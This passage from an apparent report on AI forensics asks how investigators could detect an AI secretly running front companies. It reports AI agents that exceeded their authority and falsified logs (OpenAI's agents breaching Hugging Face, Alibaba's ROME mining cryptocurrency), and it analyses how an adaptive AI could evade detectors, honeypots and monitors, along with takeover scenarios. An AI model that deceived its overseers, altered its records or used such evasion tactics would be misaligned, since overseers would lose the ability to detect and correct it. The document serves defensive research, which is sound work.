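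Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had falsified some of the records. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, tool records showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the falsification they saw was small in scale and aimed at the automated scorer, not human investigators, and the agents do not seem to have tried to disguise their reasoning. But the falsification succeeded, so investigators can't assume that an AI's log is accurate just because it was generated automatically.

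Records that the AI cannot alter are the best check. While responding to the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents had taken over. It matched these with its own systems' logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. An agent that falsified its transcript at OpenAI would also have had to falsify the copies at Hugging Face to avoid a mismatch. Such comparisons can verify what the agents did but not why, because only the transcripts recorded their reasoning.

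### Alibaba's mining agent

Choosing what to record matters as much as protecting the records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how ROME, an AI agent at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, did two things its task did not authorise. It used some of the company's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency (doing calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins), and it opened a hidden connection to an outside computer.

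Criminals often hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, so someone who saw only the processor use and the outside connection might reasonably have suspected an intruder. Blockchain tracing would not have corrected the mistake, since coins mined by a thief and by an AI look the same on the ledger. An investigator would need records of the agent's actions at the time to link it to the mining.

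The paper proposes that operators declare in advance what an agent may do and then check the agent's records against that declaration. A list of permitted destinations could have flagged ROME's outside connection, but only if the agent had opened it with a tool that recorded the destination. Similarly, the check could have detected the mining only if the agent had started it through a recorded tool. Operators would therefore also need records from the machines themselves, such as network traffic and processor use.

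Several organisations may hold parts of the evidence about a suspected AI controller, and each part answers a different question.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions, outputs and reasoning | The model's developer or whoever runs the model | Which decisions followed a person's instructions | Whether a person gave instructions elsewhere |
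| Customer account and payments | The developer or a cloud company | Who rented the model or computers | Whether the customer is a human intermediary |
| Network traffic and processor use | The owner of the computers | When the AI was active and what it connected to | What it was trying to achieve |
| Activity on outside services | Banks, websites and other companies | What the AI did, independently of its operator | Who chose the action |

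For Northmere, the instructions would be the most valuable. If a developer's records went back to the day the investor first used its model, and contained two years of trades, salaries and lobbying plans but no messages from a person, that would be good evidence of AI direction. Records of only the last month would be much less useful, because a person might have set the goal at the start and seen no need to change it.

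### If the operator keeps no records

In the cases so far, large companies could examine their own systems and were willing to publish at least some of what they found. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn of attacks by an AI running on private computers, "beyond the reach of any model provider or cloud host". They also expect attackers to divide their work among several companies' models, so that no company sees enough to recognise the whole operation. A hidden controller using either method would deprive investigators of the kind of evidence that settled the Hugging Face case.

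Even if OpenAI had refused to help, Hugging Face would still have had the server name, the outside account and the logs it recovered. Police could have asked the company that hosted the account who had been using it. The answer might well have led to OpenAI, but an outsider would have found it very hard to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had belonged to a Chinese company, and predicts "an international crisis". A foreign government that denied ordering the attack might be telling the truth, but its rivals would have little reason to believe it without seeing the transcripts.

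If investigators could locate and seize the computers, they might find the model, its harness and any notes it had kept. Otherwise they would have to search for a human in control and draw conclusions from not finding one. The more thorough the search, the more they could conclude. Suppose that among 100 suspicious cases, one is an AI acting alone and 99 have a person behind them.

| Chance that the search finds a person who is there | People still hidden after the search | Chance that a case with nobody found is an AI alone |
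| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 49.5 | 2% |
| 90% | 9.9 | 9% |
| 99% | 1 | 50% |

If an AI acts alone in one in 100 cases, and investigators find no one using a search that detects 99 out of 100 hidden people, the chance that an AI was acting alone is still only about 50%. If the proportion were one in 1,000, the chance would be about 9%. Nobody knows the actual proportion, and real searches are probably far less reliable when the person is a skilled criminal or a foreign intelligence officer. When the operator's records are missing, investigators may therefore have to leave the question open.

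### People who blame an AI

People may also claim that an AI acted alone when they were directing it themselves. People on the forum Moltbook had good reasons to do so, since a post about machine consciousness could attract worldwide attention and one cryptocurrency associated with the forum rose by 1,800%. Anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the forum. *When Agents Talk* also describes people who bypassed the check meant to keep humans out and used the forum for spam.

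Avoiding blame could be an even stronger motive. The criminal who runs a dozen shell companies with AI might tell a court that he had only asked his agent to make money and that the fraud was the agent's idea. A company might say the same about price-fixing. Courts would find it hard to dismiss this defence out of hand now that OpenAI's agents have attacked another company without instructions.

Investigators could start by asking for the complete transcripts, including every message from a person. A defendant who could produce only selected extracts would be less convincing, although some systems do not keep complete records. Investigators could also check who benefited and whether the defendant tried to stop the agent after learning what it was doing. If he kept the money and let the agent continue, he at least accepted what it was doing, whoever first thought of it.

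Another test would be to run the same model with the same instructions and see whether it misbehaved again. If it committed fraud in 40 of 100 runs, the defendant's story would be much more plausible, though he might still have told the real agent what to do through another channel. If it committed none in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Someone who ran a single agent would then be claiming that something unlikely had happened. The same claim would be much easier to believe from a company with 10,000 agents, since even behaviour with a one in 1,000 chance per run would probably occur about ten times.

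## How well could an adaptive AI stay hidden?

Most published detection rates come from targets that were not reacting to the detector. The Telegram campaigns in *TeleTwin* did not change style after a detector flagged them, and the browsing agents in *FP-Agent* weren't trying to move a pointer like a person. An adaptive AI would change its behaviour as it learned which of its fronts had been caught, so investigators should expect lower detection rates than the published ones.

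Detection rates can fall even if the AI learns nothing, because investigators catch the easiest targets first. Suppose that 50 of 100 fronts are conspicuous and 50 are discreet, and a yearly screen catches 90% of the conspicuous fronts and 10% of the discreet ones. It catches 50 fronts in the first year, leaving 5 conspicuous and 45 discreet. The next year the same screen catches only 9 of the remaining 50, or 18%. Investigators who saw their catches fall from 50 to 9 might think they had nearly solved the problem, even though 41 fronts would remain undetected.

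### Human operators already adapt

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X over three years. The accounts halved their number of posts between 2024 and 2026. They also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. The operators seem to have used AI mainly for images and translation. They did not greatly increase the number of accounts, and they reused old ones for new campaigns.

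This weakens detectors that rely on volume and timing. The company thinks the operators wanted to avoid platforms' bot detection and stand out from low-quality AI content. That is plausible, but posting data can't establish a motive, and a smaller budget could also reduce posting. The company's models had an average precision of 86%, so about one in seven of the accounts they identified was probably a mistake. The study also excluded deep-cover accounts that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine, so it may understate how far the most careful operators have adapted.

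Behaving more like humans did not make most of these accounts influential. The typical account received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. But about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers each and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post.

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The operation was also trying to use other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who uploaded to ChatGPT a document about setting up accounts that platforms would not detect. OpenAI caught both groups, so neither is a good guide to how well the most careful operators hide.

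### What an adaptive AI gains and gives up

An AI could adapt in at least five ways. Each weakens some kinds of evidence but has a cost.

| What the AI does | Evidence it weakens | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learns from which fronts investigators catch | Any fixed test whose results it can observe | Time, and the fronts it loses while learning |
| Varies its behaviour | Behavioural fingerprints, similar wording and shared timing | Easy coordination, and the use of its best method everywhere |
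| Stays small | Tests that need many events, and alerts about large sums | Scale |
| Acts through real people | Identity checks, bot detection and text detection | Speed, wages and some secrecy |
| Blends into legitimate AI use | AI-text detection and other signs of automation | Freedom to do what ordinary AI users don't |

An adaptive AI would learn slowly from its losses. Suppose that investigators catch 20% of fronts run in one style each year and 10% of those run in another. To be reasonably sure which style was safer, the AI would have to run about 200 fronts in each style for a year, and it would lose about 60 of the 400. This might be practical with social media accounts, but not with companies that need directors and offices. An AI that stayed small would have little experience of its own, but it could still learn from other people's failures, because indictments and research papers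 often explain how investigators caught somebody.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI attackers to vary their actions so much that few patterns recur often enough for defenders to recognise. Human attackers, by contrast, tend to develop habits. Changing the harness around web-browsing models made one fingerprint almost useless. But a controller can't vary everything, because its fronts have to serve its goal. Northmere's AI could word every lobbying letter differently, but every letter would still have to ask for more data centres.

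A small operation is less likely to be noticed. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reports that X found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which only 200 had posted in ways that could manipulate debate over US AI and energy policy. Those 200 might have lasted longer without the others, and might have lost little influence, since a large network can have a very small audience. DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". An AI has less room to stay small in business, because if it needed billions of dollars for computers, it could not earn them from a few tiny firms.

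Human operators have already built a front much like Northmere. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) calls it "Dark Clark". *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operatives appeared to control a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented person. They hired local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published was these researchers' own work, so a text detector would correctly have classified it as human-written.

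Blending in works only where AI use is already common. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports an estimate that AI-driven web traffic nearly tripled in 2025. More than 95% of it involved shopping, media or travel, and AI agents were still a tiny share of the total. An agent on a power exchange would probably have stood out more than one in an online shop. Blending in will become easier if more traders and banks adopt agents.

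### Sharing money among ten fronts

Coordination makes a group of fronts more useful to a controller, but it can also lead investigators from one front to the next. Suppose an AI runs ten firms, each with $100,000 a year to spare, and investigators have a 5% chance of exposing each firm in any year. In one version, the firms share a bank account, and investigators who expose one always find the other nine. In the other, the firms share nothing that investigators can trace.

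| | Ten fronts that share funds | Ten fronts that do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that investigators expose at least one in the first year | 40% | 40% |
| Average number exposed in the first year | 4 | 0.5 |
| Chance that investigators expose all ten within five years | 92% | About 1 in 3 million |
| Time to raise $800,000 for one lobbying campaign | One year | Eight years |

The separate firms are much safer, but none can pay for the campaign until its eighth year, and by then investigators will have exposed about a third of them. The firms also still share an aim, so investigators may connect them if all ten eventually lobby for the same obscure rule.

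Researchers who study criminal and terrorist groups have long recognised this trade-off. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, use game theory to find the communication structures that best balance secrecy and efficiency. But Everton and Cunningham, in *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment*, found no consensus on whether sparse, decentralised networks are the safest, and Crossley, in *Strengths and vulnerabilities*, notes that covert networks vary a lot in practice.

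Breaking up part of a network can make the rest harder to see. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) used Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 to calibrate a simulation. Each simulated person weighed the benefits of crime against its risks and chose whether to take part and whom to work with. The researchers simulated arrests, the recruitment of informants, and social programmes. Some interventions left more criminals active with fewer visible links between them, which the researchers call "criminal opacity amplification". Arresting the people who connected separate parts of the network was among the most effective ways to reduce crime, but the benefits faded as the network adapted.

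These arrests were simulated, so they are weak evidence of how often real arrests backfire. They still give investigators a reason to look for a front's connections before closing it, although waiting gives the AI more time to act.

An AI might face a milder trade-off than a criminal gang does. Gang members have to communicate partly because they don't fully trust one another, whereas copies of one model might share an aim and predict what the others would do, so they could coordinate with few messages. But a front that is short of money still needs a payment from somewhere.

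### What investigators have on their side

An AI has to hide from future methods as well as current ones. If Northmere's emails, payments and log-ins stay on file for ten years, investigators can re-examine them with whatever tools they have by then, which is called retrospective analysis. Two Six Technologies did something similar when it applied a new method to posts from 2024 and 2025 as well as 2026. In an older example from Mittelsteadt and colleagues, reused code connected three apparently separate families of malicious software, Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame.

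Old records can also suggest links without proving them. OpenAI found that an account in a later Chinese operation had posted images that accounts from an earlier one had also shared, but said this was not enough to establish a connection. Retrospective analysis also works only if somebody keeps the records, and the US Treasury does not plan to keep US persons' ownership reports.

Investigators can make it harder for an AI to learn what gave it away by keeping some detectors secret. If a platform closes the account of one of Northmere's 30 supposed residents without explanation, the AI can't tell whether the cause was the wording, the payment card or a complaint from a neighbour. The platform could also wait and close several accounts together, so that the timing reveals less. But secrecy makes it harder for innocent people to challenge a mistake and for outsiders to measure error rates.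 The defence in the Bitcoin Fog trial made the same complaint about the tracing software.

Organisations that each hold part of the evidence can compare what they have, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did after the July intrusion. DiResta describes an earlier example from October 2022, when Twitter gave outside researchers posts from six networks, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. Within a week, two research groups had published an analysis that also discussed the limits of Twitter's attribution.

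The US government may have dismantled much of its ability to monitor influence operations, according to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an exchange where AI developers and cloud companies would share signs of AI-run attacks. Schroeder and colleagues propose an international observatory that would combine technical signals with journalism and reports from whistleblowers. Either could help connect what a bank can see of Northmere with what a model developer can see, but pooling people's data creates a privacy risk.

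A single mistake can expose a whole network. The operators of Dark Clark had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors about what they had done. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, saying that the shortcut "helped get them caught". The reports described the fake research centre and a scheme in which the operators had impersonated an education authority in Peru. The operators also used the reports to claim credit for events they had not caused, so investigators had to check the reports against other evidence.

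An AI would have no superiors to impress, but it might need stored notes to remember its plans, and its copies might need a way to exchange messages. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived people. The list includes only incidents that someone noticed, so it shows that AI agents sometimes fail to conceal their actions, but not how often they succeed.

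The more steps an operation takes, the more chances there are to detect it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' chances of success. For example, an operation with 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of exposing it, has an 82% chance of finishing undetected. Raising the risk to 5% per step cuts that to 36%.

Investigators can also use AI. In the earlier base-rate example, checking every flagged firm would take one person about 400 years. If an AI agent could check a firm in ten minutes, 100 agents would finish in about a week. The agents would still need evidence that distinguished Northmere from other firms with a reclusive investor. Investigators would also need reason to trust the agents, because one that shared the hidden AI's aims might deliberately fail to report it.

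### Setting traps for rogue AIs

A honeypot is a decoy that investigators set up to attract a particular kind of target. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* is a dashboard for decoys that look like computers with weak security. The decoys contain instructions that an AI might follow but an ordinary hacking program would not. The researchers then use the timing of an attacker's responses to help confirm that it is an AI.

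By December 2025, the decoys had recorded 16.6 million interactions, with 14 potential AI agents and 3 confirmed ones. An early version of the accompanying paper, *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), had reported 6 potential agents in about 813,000 interactions. The numbers may be low because AI attackers were still rare among ordinary hacking programs, or because newer agents ignored the planted instructions, since developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. Capable agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent recognised 97% of honeypots when it had clues to look for and 19% without them.

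To find an AI that trades electricity, investigators would need a different decoy, such as an offer valuable to a rogue AI but of little use to an ordinary firm. Few innocent firms would respond, so even a decoy that missed most fronts could be useful. Suppose 5% of the 100 fronts in the earlier example responded, along with one in a million innocent firms. Investigators would then check 5 fronts and 10 innocent firms, so a third of their alarms would be correct, compared with 0.09% for the single test in that example. Nobody has shown that such a decoy would work, and a careful AI might send an unwitting employee to make the enquiry.

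Traps could slow down an AI even if it never falls for one. If it suspects that some offers of computers or money are decoys, it has to investigate each offer or turn down some real ones.

### Identifying AI agents and proving personhood

An agent ID is a lasting digital credential that an AI agent presents to the services it uses. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say it needs three parts: a unique identifier that is hard to forge, information about the agent and who is responsible for it, and a registry that can confirm or cancel the credential. For example, a hospital's claims agent could present an ID naming the hospital, the underlying model and the one task the agent may perform.

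They recommend that critical infrastructure operators start by requiring IDs from all outside agents. A power exchange that did this could concentrate on automated activity with no ID, which would make it harder for a hidden AI to blend in with legitimate agents. But the scheme works only if many agents have IDs, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect most agents on attackers' own computers to have none. A valid ID also can't show that an agent is doing what its owner declared. And because an agent uses the same ID across services, the ID could reveal, for example, which banks and clinics its user deals with.

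A hidden AI could avoid the agent ID scheme by posing as a person. To prevent this, services would have to ask everyone without an agent ID to prove they were human. Personhood credentials are meant to provide that proof, ideally without revealing who the person is. Schroeder and colleagues suggest rechecking people from time to time to limit the hijacking of verified accounts. They also warn that biometric checks carry privacy risks and that real-name rules could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

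Credentials would work better against stolen identities than against people who willingly lend theirs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says a group of Russian accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community. Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. A website that required each expert to confirm their affiliation with a credential would have prevented this. It would not have stopped the real researchers at the fake centre in Latin America, who could have truthfully confirmed that they worked there.

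People can also rent out their personhood credentials. If each costs $50 a month, 30 fake residents would cost Northmere's AI $1,500 a month, which is probably affordable. Ten thousand would cost $500,000 a month, and everyone who rented out a credential would be a potential witness. Personhood credentials could therefore limit the size of a fake movement.

### Would a far more capable AI defeat all of this?

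To detect an AI, investigators need it to make a mistake or leave a pattern that somebody recognises. A far more capable AI would make fewer mistakes, anticipate investigators' methods and recognise most traps. It might also persuade witnesses to stay quiet or break into the systems that hold the evidence. On this view, investigators would catch only the less capable AIs, and their success would give false reassurance about the rest.

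The usual reply is that however intelligent an AI is, others still hold records of what it did. When Northmere receives its capital, both its own bank and the sending bank record the payment. The director remembers what her investor told her to do. To remove all the evidence, the AI would have to alter every copy consistently, including offline backups, and each break-in could lead to its discovery. If it had a 90% chance of altering each organisation's records unnoticed, and the chances were independent, it would succeed at all ten of ten organisations only about 35% of the time. If greater skill raised the chance to 99%, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

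But the AI may not need to erase anything. The bank's record of Northmere's capital is accurate and looks like the record of any other investment, so someone would need a reason to examine it and would then have to understand what it means. A more capable AI would be better at ensuring that its records had an ordinary explanation. So even though evidence would probably survive, investigators might not find it or interpret it correctly.

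The protection the records give depends largely on what the AI needs to do. If it can reach its goal through transactions that thousands of innocent firms also make, greater intelligence could keep it hidden for a very long time. If it needs something rare, such as control of a large share of a country's computing power, it will have to deal with suppliers, regulators and competitors who have their own reasons to ask who is buying. A smarter AI might find a way to need less, but it could not make such a large purchase look common.

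## Would detection come before control was lost for good?

Even a well-hidden front may eventually be discovered, but the discovery is of little use unless people still have enough time to stop the AI. Records of human fraud, hacking and espionage give some idea of how long detection takes, but nobody has data on how long an AI would need to put itself permanently beyond human control.

### Five steps that take time

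Investigators would have to get through at least five steps to stop Northmere's AI:

1. *Noticing*: somebody sees that one front is odd. A bank might start to wonder about Northmere's investor.
2. *Linking*: investigators connect Northmere with the AI's other firms and accounts.
3. *Recognising an AI*: they find good evidence that an AI makes the decisions and that no person directs it.
4. *Being believed*: they convince a court, a regulator or a minister.
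5. *Acting*: the authorities freeze the accounts, find the computers and shut down every copy of the AI.

The order can vary, since a bank can freeze an account before anyone suspects an AI. But if the authorities close only Northmere, the AI can keep operating through its other fronts.

The last step can be slow even for a company that owns the computers. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Three days later, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of internal models, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too. If Northmere's AI ran on rented computers in several countries, the authorities would have to get warrants and locate the computers, neither of which OpenAI had to do.

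### A simple model of discovery

In the simplest model, a hidden front has the same chance of discovery every day. If the mean delay before discovery is *m*, the chance on any one day is about one day divided by *m*, or 1 in 365 when *m* is a year. Multiplying the daily chances of staying hidden gives exp(−*T*/*m*) as the chance that the front is still hidden at time *T*, so the chance of discovery by then is 1 − exp(−*T*/*m*).

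If discovery takes 12 months on average, the chance of discovery is 39% within 6 months and 86% within 24 months. Discovery is only the first step, so the table also shows the chance of finishing all five steps in time if the other four take a further five months.

| Time until the point of no return | Somebody notices in time | All five steps finish in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 39% | 8% |
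| 12 months | 63% | 44% |
| 24 months | 86% | 79% |

The later steps matter most when time is short. Cutting them from five months to one would raise the chance of success from 79% to 85% with two years available, and from 8% to 34% with six months.

The chance of discovery is unlikely to be exactly constant, though it is convenient to assume so. Investigators usually catch the most conspicuous fronts first, so a front that has survived for five years may be less likely to be discovered next month than a new one. The chance could instead rise over time if a front grows or investigators get better tools.

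### When one discovery leads to the rest

A controller with many fronts gives investigators more chances to detect it. If ten independent fronts each take an average of 12 months to detect, investigators will find the first after 1.2 months on average, and they have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one within six months. But if they have to find each front separately, they will need about 35 months on average to find all ten.

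Investigators need a discovery that leads to the other fronts. If each front they find has a 20% chance of exposing the whole network, perhaps through a shared bank account, they have a 56% chance of exposing it within six months. If each front has only a 2% chance, their chance of exposing the network in that time falls to 8%, even though they will still have found about four fronts on average. They might take those four discoveries as a sign that they were winning.

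### How long human schemes stay hidden

The largest set of figures is for occupational fraud, meaning fraud that people commit against the organisations they work for. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. In the constant-chance model, this median corresponds to a mean of about 17 months, because a few very long cases pull the mean up.

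| Time since the fraud began | Share of cases detected | Model with a 12-month median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 33% | 29% |
| 12 months | 56% | 50% |
| 24 months | 78% | 75% |
| 60 months | 95% | 97% |

The model fits these cases surprisingly well, though they include more very short and very long frauds than it predicts, as one would expect if some frauds are much easier to detect than others.

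AI fronts would probably take longer to detect than these frauds did. An organisation that loses money to fraud has reason to look for it, whereas Northmere pays its staff and suppliers on time. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees, but Northmere's employees see little to report. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. A hidden controller is more like an owner, because it can decide what its subordinates see.

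Actively looking for fraud seems to help find it sooner. Cases found through surveillance had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those the organisation learned about from the police. Some of this difference may be because surveillance catches simpler frauds.

Network intrusions usually come to light much faster. Mandiant reported a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. But many criminals want a quick effect, and a company soon notices when its files stop working. For espionage, where the intruder wants to stay in the network, the median was 122 days, the same as for North Korea's remote workers. An AI quietly building up money and influence would be more like the spies.

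Intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM lasted far longer, nearly 400 days in some cases, often on network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't monitor. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they noticed the intruder, they had lost the evidence of how it got in. Late detection can therefore make it harder to link fronts and identify whoever or whatever controls them.

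### Five years of forged documents

Covert influence operations can run for years before anyone exposes them, even though they have to publish something. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that spread forged documents and false stories, began in about 2014, and researchers exposed it only in 2019. Euromaidan Press' *Report reveals Russian six-year-long disinfo operation that relied on forged docs* recounts how the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab started from 16 accounts that Facebook had removed that May. The research firm Graphika then traced the operation between November 2019 and May 2020 and found more than 2,500 pieces of content on over 300 platforms.

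The operators abandoned most of their social media accounts after a single post, according to Courthouse News. An account with one post gives investigators almost no behaviour to compare with that of other accounts, but it also has little chance of winning a following. Investigators took about five years to notice the operation and another year to map it. Even after linking so much material, Graphika could not identify the organisation in charge, according to Information Professionals Association's *New “Secondary Infektion” Report Traces Large-Scale Russian Information Operations Campaign*.

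### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments, had real products, customers and employees but was also an intelligence front. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found that American intelligence services and Germany's foreign intelligence service jointly owned the company from 1970. The company exported machines with weak encryption that its owners could break. The Americans controlled nearly every part of the business, including hiring and machine design, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald.

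People had suspected Crypto AG long before anyone published proof. In 1992, Iran detained one of the company's representatives for several months, according to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*. Swiss foreign intelligence obtained reliable information about the company's owners from autumn 1993, but it told no minister. In 1994 and 1995, the Swiss federal police investigated the company, and the justice minister tried to establish who owned it. The police had to stop without an answer, although foreign intelligence already had it.

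Swiss ministers learned the truth only in late 2019. Journalists published details from a classified CIA history in February 2020, 50 years after the purchase, when other firms had already taken over the business. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, said that the documents were new but the rigged machines were not really news. By then, the difficulty had been getting proof to people who were willing to use it, rather than noticing the rigging.

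Swiss intelligence also had a reason to stay quiet. It used what it had learned to obtain the technical details and customer lists it needed to break the weak encryption itself, later with American consent. Similarly, a government that found an AI behind Northmere might stay quiet so that it could use the firm, or keep the data centres the firm was helping to build.

Crypto AG is an extreme case, so it can't show how long a typical front lasts. Powerful states protected it and kept the most important evidence secret, which an AI might be unable to arrange. But the secret survived even though many people in several countries knew it.

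### The cases missing from the figures

All these figures exclude undiscovered schemes. ACFE acknowledges that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable. A list of known intelligence fronts compiled in 1980 would probably have omitted Crypto AG, which would have made the average delay before discovery look shorter.

The bias can be very large for a new kind of scheme. Suppose that 100 AI fronts all started two years ago and that the true mean delay before detection is ten years. Investigators would have found about 18 of them by now. Those 18 would have stayed hidden for just under 12 months on average, because none could have stayed hidden for more than two years. Anyone who looked only at the known cases would conclude that fronts stay hidden for about a year on average, rather than ten.

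ACFE's figures suffer less from this problem, because they cover frauds that came to light in a recent period and could have started long before. But they still omit frauds that nobody detects. Investigators could get a better estimate by planting test cases, such as simulated fronts run with the authorities' permission, and recording how many remained hidden after a fixed time. These tests would only measure how well investigators find fronts similar to the simulated ones.

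### How fast could an AI take over?

Some writers expect a takeover to be too fast, or too well hidden, for investigators to stop. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered the possibility of an AI going from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days. If fronts take 12 months to discover on average, the chance of discovering one within three days is less than 1%.

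Bostrom's takeover scenario also includes a period of secret preparation before the AI acts openly. Northmere would belong to this period, so the period's length matters more to investigators than the speed of the final attack. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. If he is right, a long stretch without incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

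Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), emphasize the gap in ability more. They tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its developer's control and secretly gathers resources. They don't claim to know how a real superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would win, but they expect it to find a way people had not foreseen. On this view, exposing its fronts a few months early might change nothing. They therefore want an international halt to the development of more capable AI. Forensic techniques would then be most useful before a superintelligence existed, for catching weaker AIs and perhaps anyone who violated the halt.

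Others, including the Institute for Security and Technology, expect a slower build-up with warnings along the way. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the institute adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts watch for seven indicators, including scheming, deception and acquiring resources without authorisation, which covers recruiting human help, and then assign a warning level. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research. At level 3, several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern, and at level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

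Forensics would help most if an AI needs several years to build up its power and its early attempts are clumsy. Exposing one AI front could then prompt governments to look for others and restrict the AIs that might run them. A front would also be evidence for several warning indicators, but it raises the warning level only if somebody finds it. A low level could therefore mean either that AIs are behaving well or that they are successfully hiding their fronts.

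The evidence so far gives some reason to expect early warnings. AI agents have already deceived people and exceeded their authority in ways that people noticed. This doesn't rule out a treacherous turn, because a more capable AI might have the same aims and hide them better, so it would be a mistake to count on a warning before one.

### Power that people hand over openly

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. People could lose control permanently even if no AI ever plotted against them.

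In this scenario, Northmere's director might announce that an AI now runs the company, and her competitors might do the same to keep up. Politicians might then come to rely on AI for advice and on AI-run companies for revenue. Each decision could be legal, public and sensible on its own. Investigators would have no front to expose, and even a perfect test for AI direction would only confirm what the firms had already disclosed.

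Forensic techniques would have a much smaller role here. Investigators could use them to check whether firms that claimed to have a human in charge really did, or to help measure how many important decisions people still made. But if people already know that AI is taking over and can't agree to stop it, better attribution won't help them. They would need to change the incentives, for example by requiring human control of some decisions even where AI is cheaper.

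Open and hidden takeovers could also happen together. If thousands of firms had openly put an AI in charge, Northmere would stand out much less. Its AI might then be able to make decisions openly and hide only that it was no longer acting for its owner.

### What METR found in 2026

The best evidence on whether current AIs could run a hidden operation comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received non-public information about how the companies used them. It asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

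According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

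When results were easy to check, the agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills a hidden controller would need most. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

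METR also tested the defences by having one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. The best models still needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a monitor that read their reasoning would have had a similar advantage. METR therefore thought current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

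These findings are reassuring about cases where a company searches its own computers for agents it already suspects, but less so about Northmere. Its bank can't read the AI's reasoning, and the police can't shut down computers they haven't found. They also describe models from early 2026, and METR expected the findings to become outdated quickly.

The Hugging Face attack two months later fits both parts of METR's conclusion. OpenAI's agents ran a large unauthorised operation, and OpenAI uncovered it within about a day of starting an investigation after the alert on 19 July. Until then, however, nobody had been conducting the kind of active investigation METR had in mind.

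### Alerts that did not stop the attack

OpenAI had several chances to investigate before the attack on Hugging Face's systems, which took place between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

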